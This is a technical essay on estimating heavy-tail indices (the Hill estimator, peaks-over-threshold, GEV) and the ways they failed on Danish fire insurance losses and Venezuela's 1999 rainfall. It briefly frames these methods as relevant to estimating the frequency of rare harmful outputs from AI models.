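# Where tail-index estimation went wrong in hydrology, finance and insurance, and what that means for estimating rare AI failures

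## What a tail index is and how it is estimated

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values of a random quantity, such as the highest flood in a century, the worst day on a stock exchange or the costliest storm. Its users usually want the probability of an event bigger than any on record. An engineer needs that probability to decide how high to build a dike, and an insurer needs it to decide how much money to hold in reserve. They estimate it by fitting a formula to the largest values on record and extending it to larger ones. The result depends mostly on one number in the formula, the tail index, which measures how quickly the probability of an event falls as the event gets larger. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem when they try to estimate, from a limited number of tests, how often a model will do something harmful across the much larger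 number of requests it receives in use.

The next event can be far larger than any on record. *Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool* (Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1999) begins with the yearly loss ratios (claims relative to premiums) of earthquake insurance in California. From 1971 to 1993 the ratio stayed below 50 in every year but one, when it reached 129.8. In 1994, the year of the Northridge earthquake, it was 2,272.7.

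### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its large values. A distribution has a heavy tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ~ C x^(−alpha)

Here X is the random quantity, C is a positive constant and alpha is the tail index. The wavy sign means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as x grows. The general theory also lets C change slowly with x, as a logarithm does. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^alpha, which is 2 when alpha is 1 and 16 when alpha is 4. A smaller alpha therefore means a heavier tail and more frequent extremes.

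The exponential distribution is a standard example of a light tail. If claims follow it with a mean of 10, a claim above 100 is about 150 times rarer than a claim above 50. Under a power law with an alpha of 1.5, it is less than three times rarer. Embrechts and colleagues calculated that, under the exponential model, the largest of 100 claims has a 49% chance of reaching 50 and a less than 0.5% chance of reaching 100, so an insurer who saw a claim of 100 would have good reason to drop the model.

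Alpha also determines which averages are finite. The density of a power law is proportional to x^(−alpha−1), so the average of X^m involves the integral of x^(m−alpha−1) out to infinity, which is finite only when m is smaller than alpha. The variance is therefore infinite when alpha is below 2, and so is the mean when alpha is below 1. Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but if the distribution's mean is infinite, that average never settles as losses accumulate, because occasionally a new loss is comparable to the sum of all the earlier ones.

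Embrechts and colleagues put typical values of alpha between 1 and 2 in insurance and between 2 and 5 for daily share returns. So insurers often work with losses that have a mean but no finite variance. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, give an example of such losses from 15 years of insurance claims by a multinational oil company. The largest of the 393 claims made up 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest made up 55%.

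Many authors use the shape parameter, xi, in place of alpha. For a heavy tail, xi is 1/alpha, so a larger xi means a heavier tail. Xi has the advantage of also covering the other kinds of tail. It is zero for exponential-type tails, which include those of the normal and lognormal distributions, and negative for distributions with an upper limit.

### The Hill estimator

Fedotenkov (2020), in *A Review of More Than One Hundred Pareto-Tail Index Estimators*, still ranks Bruce Hill's estimator as the most popular. Hill (1975), in *A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution*, assumed that the power law holds exactly above a known threshold u, and assumed nothing about the distribution below u.

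Suppose that k observations x₁, …, xₖ exceed u. An observation above u also exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−alpha), so its density is alpha u^alpha x^(−alpha−1). Multiplying the densities of the k observations gives the likelihood of a given alpha, and the logarithm of that product is

k log(alpha) − alpha [log(x₁/u) + … + log(xₖ/u)] − (terms without alpha)

Maximum likelihood means choosing the alpha that makes this expression as large as possible. Its derivative is k/alpha minus the sum in square brackets. Setting the derivative to zero gives

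xi = 1/alpha = (1/k) [log(x₁/u) + … + log(xₖ/u)]

This is the Hill estimator: the average logarithm of the ratio between each large observation and the threshold.

Log(X/u) exceeds t with probability e^(−alpha t), so it is exponentially distributed with mean 1/alpha, which is xi. The Hill estimate is therefore an average of k exponential draws. An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the average has a standard error of xi/√k. This agrees with the variance that Richard L. Smith derives in the course notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*. The standard error is 20% of xi with 25 observations and 10% with 100.

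In practice nobody knows u beforehand, so analysts replace it with the (k + 1)-th largest observation. The result has the same exponential structure. *A Survey of Hill's Estimator* (Vollmer, 2003) gives the proof, which takes the gap between the logarithms of the i-th largest observation and the next largest, and multiplies it by i. The resulting values are independent exponential draws with mean xi.

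To extrapolate, the analyst counts the share of all n observations that lie above u and extends the power law from there:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) (x/u)^(−alpha)

The Hill estimate of xi is always positive, even for data with a light tail or an upper limit, because each log-excess is positive. A positive estimate is therefore not evidence that the tail is heavy.

### A worked example with five losses

Suppose an insurer has recorded five losses above a threshold of 10: 12, 15, 20, 30 and 80.

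| Loss | Ratio to threshold | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 2.08 |

The logarithms add up to 4.46, and dividing by five gives a xi of 0.89, or an alpha of 1.12. The loss of 80 accounts for nearly half of the sum. If it is left out, the other four logarithms average 0.595 and alpha rises to 1.68.

With all five losses, the estimated chance that a loss above 10 also exceeds 1,000, a hundred times the threshold, is 100^(−1.12), or about 0.6%. Without the 80, it is 100^(−1.68), or about 0.04%, which is the chance the full sample gives for exceeding 10,000. Removing one observation therefore lowers the extrapolated probability by a factor of 13 for a loss above 1,000 and by a factor of 48 for a loss above 10,000.

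The two estimates of xi hardly differ by the usual statistical standard, because the gap between them is 0.30 and the standard error of the five-loss estimate is larger, at 0.89/√5, or 0.40. Lowering xi by one standard error puts the chance of exceeding 1,000 at about 0.009%, while raising it by one standard error puts the chance at 2.8%, more than 300 times as high.

*Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) puts this in general form. If the estimate of alpha is too high by a fraction theta, the extrapolated probability of an event of size x is too low by a factor of x^(theta alpha), which grows without limit as x grows. Overestimating alpha therefore makes catastrophes look orders of magnitude rarer than they are and leads to a dike that is too low, while underestimating it leads to a dike that is higher than necessary.

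To guard against overestimating alpha, Gösgens and colleagues multiply the Hill estimate by 1 − theta. The probability that the reduced estimate is still too high shrinks roughly like e^(−k f), where k is the number of largest observations used and f = −theta − log(1 − theta). For a cut of 20%, this factor is about 0.1 when k is 100 and 0.01 when k is 200. The reduced estimate is permanently biased towards caution. Gösgens and colleagues proved that no other estimator gives the same protection with less bias if it uses the same k observations and its result does not depend on the unit of measurement.

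Hill's estimate also changes if a fixed amount is added to every figure. Switching from dollars to millions of dollars has no effect, because the formula uses only ratios. But if each loss in the example, and the threshold too, included a flat handling cost of 10, the five ratios would shrink and the estimate of xi would drop from 0.89 to 0.58, even though the differences between the losses would stay the same.

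### Excesses, yearly maxima and return periods

A more general method looks at the differences between large observations and the threshold, where Hill used ratios. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, presented an early version of it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount Y by which an observation exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

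P(Y ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + xi y/sigma)^(−1/xi)

The scale sigma is positive, and the shape xi can be positive, negative or zero. When xi is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−y/sigma), the exponential distribution. When xi is negative, excesses cannot be larger than −sigma/xi. An exact power law above u corresponds to xi = 1/alpha and sigma = u/alpha.

Fitting the GPD to excesses is called the peaks-over-threshold method. It can detect a light tail, and adding a constant to all the data doesn't change the result, but it is less precise than Hill's estimator. In large samples its standard error for xi is (1 + xi)/√k, compared with xi/√k for Hill's. When xi is 0.89, the peaks-over-threshold error is more than twice as large.

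Hydrologists often keep only the largest flood or rainfall of each year. The maximum M of a long block of observations approximately follows the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + xi (x − mu)/tau]^(−1/xi)}

Mu sets the location and tau sets the scale. Fixing xi at zero turns the GEV into the Gumbel distribution, exp{−e^(−(x − mu)/tau)}, whose tail decays exponentially.

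The GPD and the GEV have the same xi because both describe one underlying process. Suppose that large events occur at random times, independently of each other, and that the average number per year above a level x is

m(x) = [1 + xi (x − mu)/tau]^(−1/xi)

The year's maximum stays below x if no event exceeds x. If events occur independently at random times, the probability of this is e^(−m(x)), which is the GEV. An event that exceeds the threshold u also exceeds u + y with probability m(u + y)/m(u), which simplifies to (1 + xi y/sigma)^(−1/xi), where sigma = tau + xi (u − mu). This is the GPD, with the same xi as the GEV. Smith and Weissman credit Pickands with proving that the maxima of a distribution approach a GEV if and only if its excesses approach a GPD, and that the two limits have the same shape parameter.

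Engineers and insurers usually express the result as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size if conditions stay the same. A river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding its 100-year flood in any given year. The name is easy to misread, because the chance of at least one such flood is 26% over 30 years, roughly the term of a mortgage, and 63% over a century. The shape parameter, xi, controls how fast the size grows with the return period. Far out in a heavy tail, an event with a return period ten times as long is 10^xi times as large, which is about 1.6 times at a xi of 0.2 and nearly eight times at 0.89.

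### How many observations to use

All these methods require the analyst to choose a threshold where the tail begins. If the threshold is too high, the number of observations above it, k, is small and the estimate is noisy, since the standard error is xi/√k. If it is too low, the sample includes ordinary values that do not follow the power law, which biases the estimate.

Smith's notes make the trade-off explicit by adding a correction to the power law:

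P(X > x) = C x^(−alpha) (1 + d x^(−beta))

The numbers d and beta describe how the distribution departs from a pure power law at moderate sizes. The bias of the Hill estimate is proportional to d u^(−beta), so it shrinks as the threshold u rises. The variance is 1/(k alpha²), which grows as the threshold rises because fewer observations remain above it. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is smallest at a threshold in between. Even at that threshold, it falls slowly as the sample size n grows, in proportion to n^(−2 beta/(alpha + 2 beta)). If beta equals alpha, halving the typical error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

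The best threshold depends on d and beta, which nobody knows. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways to choose it and call second-order quantities of this kind "extremely difficult to estimate". Hill suggested including more and more observations until their log-excesses failed a test for an exponential distribution. As Vollmer recounts, Peter Hall and Alan Welsh showed in 1985 that this method includes too many observations. The departure from the power law is so gradual that many unsuitable observations are included before the test detects the departure.

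Many analysts estimate xi by eye. They plot the Hill estimate against k, which gives a Hill plot, and read off xi where the curve is flat. Neighbouring points share nearly all their data, so the curve wanders like a random walk and can look flat by chance. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found that the plot works well only when the data come from something very close to a pure power law. They wrote that "one would have to be paranormal" to read the right value with confidence from a plot made from 5,000 simulated values with a true xi of 5. They advise drawing a second plot with k on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to the small values of k, but some plots never settle on any scale.

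The choice of how many observations to keep can greatly change the estimates. Belzile and Davison applied 21 selection procedures, nearly all built on Hill's estimator, to daily summer rainfall in the Italian city of Padova. The record was much longer than most analysts have, with 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm from 1878 to 2016. The procedures kept anywhere from 1 to 665 observations. Estimates of xi ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, and estimates of the 100-year rainfall ranged from 48 mm to 348 mm.

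The lowest figure can't be right, because 41 days in the record had more than 48.5 mm. The highest, 348 mm, is harder to rule out. No day in the record came near it, but if it were the true 100-year level, there would still be about a one in four chance of no such day in 139 summers.

Belzile and Davison also tried 14 procedures that fit the GPD. Their estimates of xi also varied, from 0.07 to 0.24, but the 100-year level stayed between 108 mm and 125 mm because the fitted scale changed to offset each change in the fitted shape. The GPD is clearly the safer tool for this record, but the underlying difficulty remains because ordinary values in most data blend gradually into the tail. Belzile and Davison conclude that there is no "correct threshold" to find.

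### What the theory assumes

The formulas above depend on four assumptions: the draws are independent, their distribution does not change, the records are complete, and the threshold is far enough into the tail. At least one of these assumptions fails in each of the seven cases that follow.

Extremes are not independent when they arrive in clusters, as they do in a week of storms or in the days around a stock market crash. Drees and colleagues list several kinds of dependent data for which the Hill estimator still approaches the true xi as the sample grows. But the standard error xi/√k no longer holds, because it assumes independent observations, and five days of rain from one weather system give little more information than one day. In simulations by Belzile and Davison, dependence between successive values hardly affected the choice of threshold, but it produced a large bias in the estimated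 return levels unless the analyst allowed for it.

The distribution must also stay the same throughout the years of the record and the years the forecast covers. Mild violations are common and manageable. For example, rain in Padova differs by season, so Belzile and Davison used only the summer months. A regime change is more serious because the process that produces the data changes, as when a dam is built upstream or a central bank drops a policy, and a tail estimated from the old data no longer describes the new data. A larger sample from before the change does not help, and its smaller standard error makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

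Missing data distort the estimate mainly when the missing values are among the largest. A missing small loss changes only the count n, but a missing large one changes the estimate, as deleting the 80 did in the example. Short records tend to lack the largest events even when no data are missing. For example, a 50-year series has a 60% chance of containing no 100-year flood.

The GPD and the GEV are limiting distributions. They become more accurate as the threshold (for the GPD) or the block length (for the GEV) increases, but for some distributions this happens very slowly. For example, excesses of the normal distribution have a limiting xi of zero, yet Belzile and Davison note that fitting the GPD to normal data in practice gives a negative xi, as if the values had an upper bound.

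The data alone also cannot establish that the threshold is far enough out, as Gösgens and colleagues explain. If we change a distribution only above the level that one draw in a million exceeds, a sample of 1,000 draws has at most a 0.1% chance of including a value from the changed part. Otherwise the sample and every estimate made from it are the same as before, whatever the new tail looks like. The same paper concludes that an estimator could guard against too high an alpha for all heavy-tailed distributions at once only if its estimate of alpha shrank towards zero regardless of the data. Any usable extrapolation therefore assumes that the pattern among the largest observations continues beyond them, and that assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the river, the market or the storm.

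## Danish fire insurance losses: an estimate that depends on the threshold

Fires in Denmark caused 2,156 losses of more than one million kroner each between 1980 and 1990. The reinsurer Copenhagen Re made the figures available to researchers, who have used them to test methods for heavy tails ever since. The review *Danish fire insurance data* (2024) counts them among the best-known data in the study of insurance claims. They are about as good as such data get, because the record includes nearly every loss above one million and one fire is rarely related to another. Even so, the estimate of xi and the price of insurance against the largest fires both depend on where the analyst decides that the tail begins.

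### Pricing a layer of large losses

*Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) used the data to price a reinsurance contract, which an insurer buys to pass on part of its largest losses. Each loss includes damage to buildings and contents as well as lost profits, in 1985 prices. The contract covers a "layer" from 50 million to 200 million kroner, so the reinsurer pays the part of each loss above 50 million, up to a maximum of 150 million. The average payout per recorded loss is the area under P(X > x) between 50 and 200 million. Only six recorded losses fell in that range, and the largest, 263 million, was above it.

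One approach is to fit a single curve to all 2,156 losses. An exact power law from one million upwards has a xi of about 0.79, which is the Hill estimate for the whole record. It predicts about 13 losses between 50 and 200 million, twice as many as occurred. A lognormal curve fits better, though McNeil found its tail slightly too thin for the largest losses. One loss in 10,000 exceeds 1,453 million under the power law and 239 million under the lognormal. The average payout is 0.41 million under the power law and 0.10 million under the lognormal (McNeil's table swaps these two figures). Small fires make up most of the record and largely determine both curves.

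McNeil therefore fitted the GPD to the losses above each of several thresholds. Amounts in this table are in millions of kroner.

| Threshold | Losses above it | xi (standard error) | Level that 1 loss in 200 exceeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 44 | 129 | 603 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 46 | 147 | 770 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 43 | 122 | 524 | 0.19 |
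| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 40 | 95 | 306 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 38 | 103 | 477 | 0.15 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 4 million nearly doubles the estimated payout and multiplies the 1-in-10,000 loss level by 2.5. Denmark recorded about 196 losses a year, so that level has a return period of about 51 years, far longer than the 11-year record. The 1-in-200 level, which about 11 recorded losses exceeded, hardly changes. Offsetting changes in scale kept the GPD results for Padova steady, but this works only near the data, and the 100-year rainfall there was within the range of a 139-year record.

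A common way to choose the threshold is to use a mean excess plot, which shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which losses above u exceed it. If the tail follows a GPD with xi between 0 and 1, the plot rises in a straight line with slope xi/(1 − xi). McNeil saw the Danish plot straighten above 10 million and perhaps again above 20 million, but it was nearly straight throughout, so there was no clear choice of threshold.

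The estimates also depend heavily on the largest loss. When McNeil removed it from the roughly 110 losses above the 10 million threshold, xi fell from 0.50 to 0.39 and the average payout from 0.13 to 0.09 million. The 1-in-10,000 level fell to 201 million, well below the loss he had removed. When he instead added an imaginary loss of 350 million, xi rose to 0.60 and the payout to 0.19 million. McNeil advises analysts to check the accuracy of the largest entries and not to discard them as outliers.

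### A second reading of the same losses

Resnick (1997), in *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, thought the estimate of xi at the 10 million threshold was too low. Resnick plotted the sorted logarithms of the losses against the values expected from an exponential distribution. A power law gives a straight line with slope xi on such a plot, and the Danish losses of one million or more lay remarkably close to a straight line. Resnick used this plot and others to settle on an alpha of 1.4, or a xi of 0.71. McNeil's fit above 10 million corresponds to an alpha of 2.01.

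The gap matters because the variance is finite only when alpha is above 2. Insurers often set a premium at the expected payout plus a charge proportional to the payout's variance. For a contract without an upper limit, that formula gives a finite premium at an alpha of 2.01 and an infinite one at 1.4. The mean is finite at both values, though it is infinite for some bank losses.

The data above 10 million kroner can't show which reading is right, because 0.71 is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.50. The choice depends on whether fires that cost a few million kroner help predict fires that cost a hundred million. Resnick's straight line suggests that they do. But the power law fitted to all the losses predicts too many large ones, which is a reason to give the small fires less weight.

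Resnick also tested whether the losses were independent, and nearly all the tests found no problem. The exception, a rank test, counts the pairs of losses in which the later one is larger. The count was 105,651 below the 1,161,545 expected by chance. Resnick used a standard deviation of 50,072, which makes the shortfall barely significant. But the variance of this count for n independent draws is n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72, which gives a standard deviation of about 16,700 and a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Recorded losses therefore tended to get smaller over the 11 years. The test covers losses of every size, so it doesn't show whether the tail changed too.

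Despite these difficulties, Drees and colleagues present the Danish losses as a case where the Hill plot works well, and the tail index is harder to estimate for many other data sets.

### Why a Hill plot can fail to settle

If the data follow an exact power law, the Hill estimate has almost no bias and is most accurate at the right-hand end of the plot, where k is largest. For other heavy tails, the analyst needs a range of k where the random error is already small and the bias is not yet large. Some distributions have no such range at any realistic sample size.

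The best-known examples are power laws multiplied by a slowly varying factor. A factor varies slowly if doubling x eventually hardly changes it, as with a logarithm. Jordanova and Stehlík (2015), in *Flexible Extreme Value Inference and Hill Plots*, use the term "Hill horror" for distributions of this kind, and a plot of their Hill estimates is a Hill horror plot. One of their examples is

P(X > x) = e log(x)/x for x > e

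Both alpha and the true xi are 1. On average, the Hill estimate above a threshold u is close to the mean of log(X/u) for observations above u. That mean is the integral of P(X > x)/P(X > u) · (1/x) from u to infinity. The integral of log(x)/x² from u to infinity is (log u + 1)/u, and dividing it by log(u)/u gives

1 + 1/log u

The bias is therefore 1/log u, which shrinks extremely slowly. For a sample of 10,000, the formula gives these values:

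| k | Threshold u | Typical Hill estimate | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 1.37 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2,076 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 27,820 | 1.10 | 0.35 |

The estimates are not centred on the true value of 1 anywhere on the plot. Between k = 100 and k = 1,000 the typical estimate changes by only 0.07, less than the standard error at k = 100, so the curve can look flat there and the analyst can settle on a wrong value. Collecting more data barely helps, because halving the bias requires squaring the threshold. Getting 100 observations above a threshold takes about 81,000 draws if the bias there is 10%, and about 890 million if it is 5%.

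In this example the estimate is conservative, because it makes the tail look heavier than it is. For some other tails, the estimate of xi is too low and very large events look too rare. Drees and colleagues simulated one such tail, close to 1/(x log x), for which the same calculation gives roughly 1 − 1/log u.

### Light tails that look heavy

The Hill estimate is always positive and can be far from zero even when the true xi is zero. For example, the true xi of a lognormal distribution is zero. For a lognormal variable whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the typical Hill estimate is about 0.47 using the top 10% of the data, 0.34 using the top 1%, 0.28 using the top 0.1%, and 0.20 even using only the top millionth.

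An analyst who kept the largest 100 of 1,000 such losses would typically report an alpha of 2.1. The analyst could not detect a problem from the standard error, because its usual formula is the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of losses kept. With k = 100, the estimate is ten standard errors above zero whatever the data.

This mistake causes a small error near the data and a larger one further out. An analyst who extends a power law from the top 1% of these lognormal losses overestimates the 1-in-10,000 level by about 18% and puts the one-in-a-million level at twice its true value.

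Resnick wrote that the Hill estimator is usually uninformative when xi is zero and recommended the moment estimator, which also uses the squares of the log-excesses. If M₁ is the Hill estimate and M₂ the average squared log-excess, the formula is

xi = M₁ + 1 − 1/[2(1 − M₁²/M₂)]

For an exact power law, M₂ is about twice M₁², and the formula gives back the Hill estimate. For light tails it usually gives a lower value. With the top 10% of exponential data, the Hill estimate is typically 0.32 and the moment estimate 0.04. But with the top 10% of the lognormal data above, the moment estimate is still 0.31, and with the top 1% it is 0.25. The moment estimator can therefore identify an exponential tail in a sample of ordinary size, but it can't reliably distinguish a lognormal from a power law.

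McNeil's lognormal curve for the Danish data puts the 1-in-10,000 loss at 239 million, and the largest actual loss was 263 million. But 2,156 draws from that curve have a 19% chance of including at least one above 239 million, so the largest loss alone is weak evidence against the lognormal.

### Remedies and how they perform

The simplest remedy is to draw a second Hill plot with k on a logarithmic scale, as Drees and colleagues recommend. They compared the two plots by measuring how much of each plot's width has estimates close to the true xi. In large samples the rescaled plot does better for most heavy-tailed distributions, but not for an exact power law.

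They also turned the rescaled plot into an automatic rule, which picks the value that the curve stays near for longest. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations, they compared the rule's typical error with that of the best fixed k, which an analyst could find only by knowing the distribution. The rule's error was 1.0 to 1.4 times as large for the Cauchy distribution, whose tail has an alpha of 1, but 2.4 to 3.1 times as large for an exact power law, which is the easiest case to estimate.

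Other rules try to find the best k directly from the data. In *Tail Index Estimation* (2016), Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues tested several, including a double bootstrap that Danielsson and de Haan helped develop in 2001. A bootstrap draws new samples at random from the data. Here they must be smaller than the original, because full-size samples reproduce the tail badly. In each sample, the analyst compares the Hill estimate with a second estimate of xi. The difference should be zero, so its average square indicates the error at each k even though the true xi is unknown. A second round with even smaller samples shows how the best k changes with sample size, which lets the analyst scale the result up to the full record.

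Their new rule uses distance instead. For each k, the analyst fits a power law to the k largest observations and calculates the values it predicts for the largest observation, the second largest and so on through the upper part of the sample. The rule selects the k with the smallest maximum gap between predicted and actual values. It measures the gaps in the units of the data, such as kroner, because a small error in a tail probability can mean a large error in the size of a loss.

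The table gives average estimates of alpha from 10,000 simulated samples of 10,000 observations each. The eyeball rule automatically searches for the first flat stretch of the Hill plot, and the Drees–Kaufmann rule, from 1998, searches for the point where the estimates vary more than chance would explain.

| Distribution | True alpha | Distance | Eyeball | Top 5% | Drees–Kaufmann | Double bootstrap |
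|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 2 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Student's t | 4 | 3.53 | 3.48 | 2.87 | 2.64 | 2.52 |
| Symmetric stable | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Symmetric stable | 1.9 | 2.31 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Fréchet | 4 | 3.79 | 3.99 | 3.96 | 3.85 | 3.87 |

The Fréchet distribution, which is the GEV with a positive xi, is easy for every rule. Student's t with an alpha of 4 is harder, and all the rules make its tail look too heavy. The stable distribution with an alpha of 1.9 is almost normal except far out in the tail, and all the rules make its tail look too light, which is the dangerous error. Four of the five give an alpha of 2.9 or more, which implies a finite variance, though the true variance is infinite.

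The distance rule has the smallest bias in the hardest cases, but the comparison favours it somewhat because averages do not show scatter. The rule tends to keep few observations, which lowers the bias but raises the scatter. Danielsson and colleagues also found that its estimates of high quantiles were volatile and prone to outliers. They could not prove that its estimate of alpha approaches the true value as the sample grows. Such proofs exist for the double bootstrap and the Drees–Kaufmann rule, although both did worse in these tests.

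On real data, the choice of rule matters about as much as choosing the threshold directly, which the rules were meant to replace. Danielsson and colleagues applied the rules to the daily returns of 17,918 US shares. For the tail of losses, the distance rule and the double bootstrap gave estimates of alpha that differed by 1.44 on average.

### A rule with a guarantee for finite samples

*Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) gives a rule for choosing the threshold, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. Proofs about ever larger samples do not bound the error in an estimate from 2,000 losses. The rule applies to any power law with a slowly varying factor, without requiring an estimate of how the tail departs from an exact power law.

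The rule tries a series of values of k, each about 10% larger than the last, and compares each new Hill estimate with every earlier one. It stops when any difference is too large for chance to explain. The allowance for chance comes from the known distribution of an average of k exponential draws.

The guarantee is relative to an ideal k, the largest k in the series at which the bias is no bigger than the allowance for random error. In a large enough sample, with a probability the analyst sets in advance, the error is at most about three times the bound for the ideal k. But both the ideal k and the required sample size depend on the unknown distribution, so the guarantee gives no margin of error for a particular record unless the analyst assumes more about the tail.

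The simulations also used a weak version of the guarantee. Lederer and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure at 0.9, so the bound holds with at least 10% probability. They recommend a high value because stricter settings often made the rule stop too late.

They compared their rule with the Drees–Kaufmann rule and with one that Boucheron and Thomas published in 2015. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) as a percentage of the true xi, first for samples of 10,000 and then for 1,000.

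| Distribution | New rule | Boucheron–Thomas | Drees–Kaufmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with gaps | 10, then 13 | 17, then 21 | 37, then 27 |
| Stable, alpha 1.5 | 6, then 87 | 12, then 11 | 11, then 15 |
| Stable, alpha 1.7 | 11, then 72 | 20, then 21 | 21, then 26 |
| Power law times a logarithm | 46, then 75 | 21, then 30 | 21, then 27 |
| Fréchet | 25, then 80 | 8, then 14 | 5, then 34 |

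At both sample sizes, the new rule does best on the power law with gaps, an artificial distribution with no values in infinitely many intervals. It also does best on the two stable distributions with 10,000 observations, but with 1,000 its error on them rises to 72% and 87%, while the older rules stay at 26% or below. On the easy Fréchet distribution, it does worse than both older rules at either size. The Danish record has 2,156 losses, which is much closer to the smaller sample size.

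The bias formula accounts for almost all of the 46% error for the logarithmic tail. With an alpha of 2, the bias is 0.5/log u as a share of the true xi. The new rule kept 6,605 of the 10,000 observations on average, and at the corresponding threshold the formula gives a bias of 45%. The rule keeps so many because the estimates drift gradually, and the differences between them stay within the allowance for chance until most of the sample is in use. Hill's original stopping test has the same weakness.

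### What automatic selection cannot repair

A rule for choosing k selects one of the estimates on the Hill plot, and sometimes none of them is good. For the tail e log(x)/x and a sample of 10,000, the best k is between 150 and 200. An analyst who knew the distribution and used that k would still typically be off by about 17%.

Every rule tested above also assumes that the tail is a power law, so none would flag lognormal data. No rule can supply large losses missing from the record or detect a change that has not yet affected the data.

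The choice of threshold also depends on which error would cost more, which the data cannot show. McNeil suggests that a reinsurer might use the 4 million threshold for the Danish layer because charging too much is safer than charging too little, even though the GPD fits the largest losses better above 10 million. The average payout per loss is 0.24 million with the 4 million threshold and 0.13 million with the 10 million threshold. McNeil also points out that competition creates pressure to use the higher threshold, because a company that bases its price only on the largest losses can offer this layer more cheaply.

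## Venezuela's rainfall of December 1999: a tail assumed to be light

Analysts of the Danish fire losses disagreed about how heavy the tail was, but hydrologists studying rainfall on the north coast of Venezuela assumed a light one before looking at the data. They fitted yearly rainfall maxima with the Gumbel distribution, which fixes xi at zero. On 15 December 1999 the gauge at Maiquetía airport, near Caracas, recorded 410.4 mm of rain. No day since 1961 had brought more than about 140 mm.

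Another 120 mm had fallen the day before, and 290 mm fell the day after. The floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people in the coastal state of Vargas. Erhardt and Sisson (2014), in *Modelling extremes using approximate Bayesian Computation*, count the debris flows among the largest that rainfall has caused anywhere. Earlier rain also contributed. Lyon, in *Modulation of seasonal precipitation in northern Venezuela*, notes that rain from September to November had been unusually heavy, which probably left the soil soaked before the storm arrived.

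Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that earlier assessments of the airport's rainfall had given "no particular cause for concern". They re-examined the record to see whether a better analysis would have raised concern.

### Return periods from 17.6 million years to 130

The record contains the largest daily total of each year from 1951 and every daily total from 1961. Coles and Pericchi replaced the Gumbel distribution with the GEV, averaged over the uncertainty in its parameters, used the daily totals as well as the yearly maxima, and let the tail differ between seasons. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) extended the work and listed the return period of a 410 mm day under each method. All the figures below exclude the 1999 storm.

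| Model | Data | Parameters | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Yearly maxima | Best fit | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel | Yearly maxima | Averaged | 2,170,000 |
| GEV | Yearly maxima | Best fit | 4,280 |
| GEV | Yearly maxima | Averaged | 660 |
| Threshold model, one season | Daily totals | Averaged | 260 |
| Threshold model, two seasons | Daily totals | Averaged | 130 |

The largest drop comes from letting the data determine xi. For a very rare event, the return period under the GEV is approximately

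T(x) ≈ [1 + xi (x − mu)/tau]^(1/xi)

When xi is zero, this becomes e^((x − mu)/tau). A return period of 17.6 million years therefore means that the storm was about 16.7 scale units (tau) above the location (mu) of the Gumbel fit. If we keep that distance and change only xi, the return period falls as follows.

| xi | Return period (years) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17,600,000 |
| 0.05 | 186,000 |
| 0.10 | 18,300 |
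| 0.15 | 4,260 |
| 0.20 | 1,530 |
| 0.30 | 394 |

The table only illustrates the effect of xi, because in a real fit mu and tau change along with it. But it shows that a small change in xi can have a large effect, and a few decades of yearly maxima can't distinguish a xi of 0 from one of 0.15. For example, Sisson and colleagues estimated xi at 0.24 from 35 yearly maxima from San Juan in Puerto Rico, with a standard error of 0.20.

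### Averaging over what the data leave open

A best fit uses one set of parameter values as if it were certainly right. The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior distribution, which gives a weight to every combination of mu, tau and xi, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each combination explains the data. The predictive probability is the average over all combinations:

P(M > x | data) = ∫ P(M > x | mu, tau, xi) p(mu, tau, xi | data) d(mu, tau, xi)

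Here M is the largest daily total of a year and p is the adjusted weight.

Suppose that xi is equally likely to be 0, 0.15 or 0.30, and take the return periods from the table above. The yearly probabilities are about 1 in 17.6 million, 1 in 4,260 and 1 in 394. Their average is about 1 in 1,080, compared with 1 in 4,260 for the middle value of xi alone. The heaviest tail contributes more than 90% of the average. Far out in the tail, increasing xi raises the probability by more than an equal decrease lowers it, so uncertainty about xi raises the estimated probability of extreme events.

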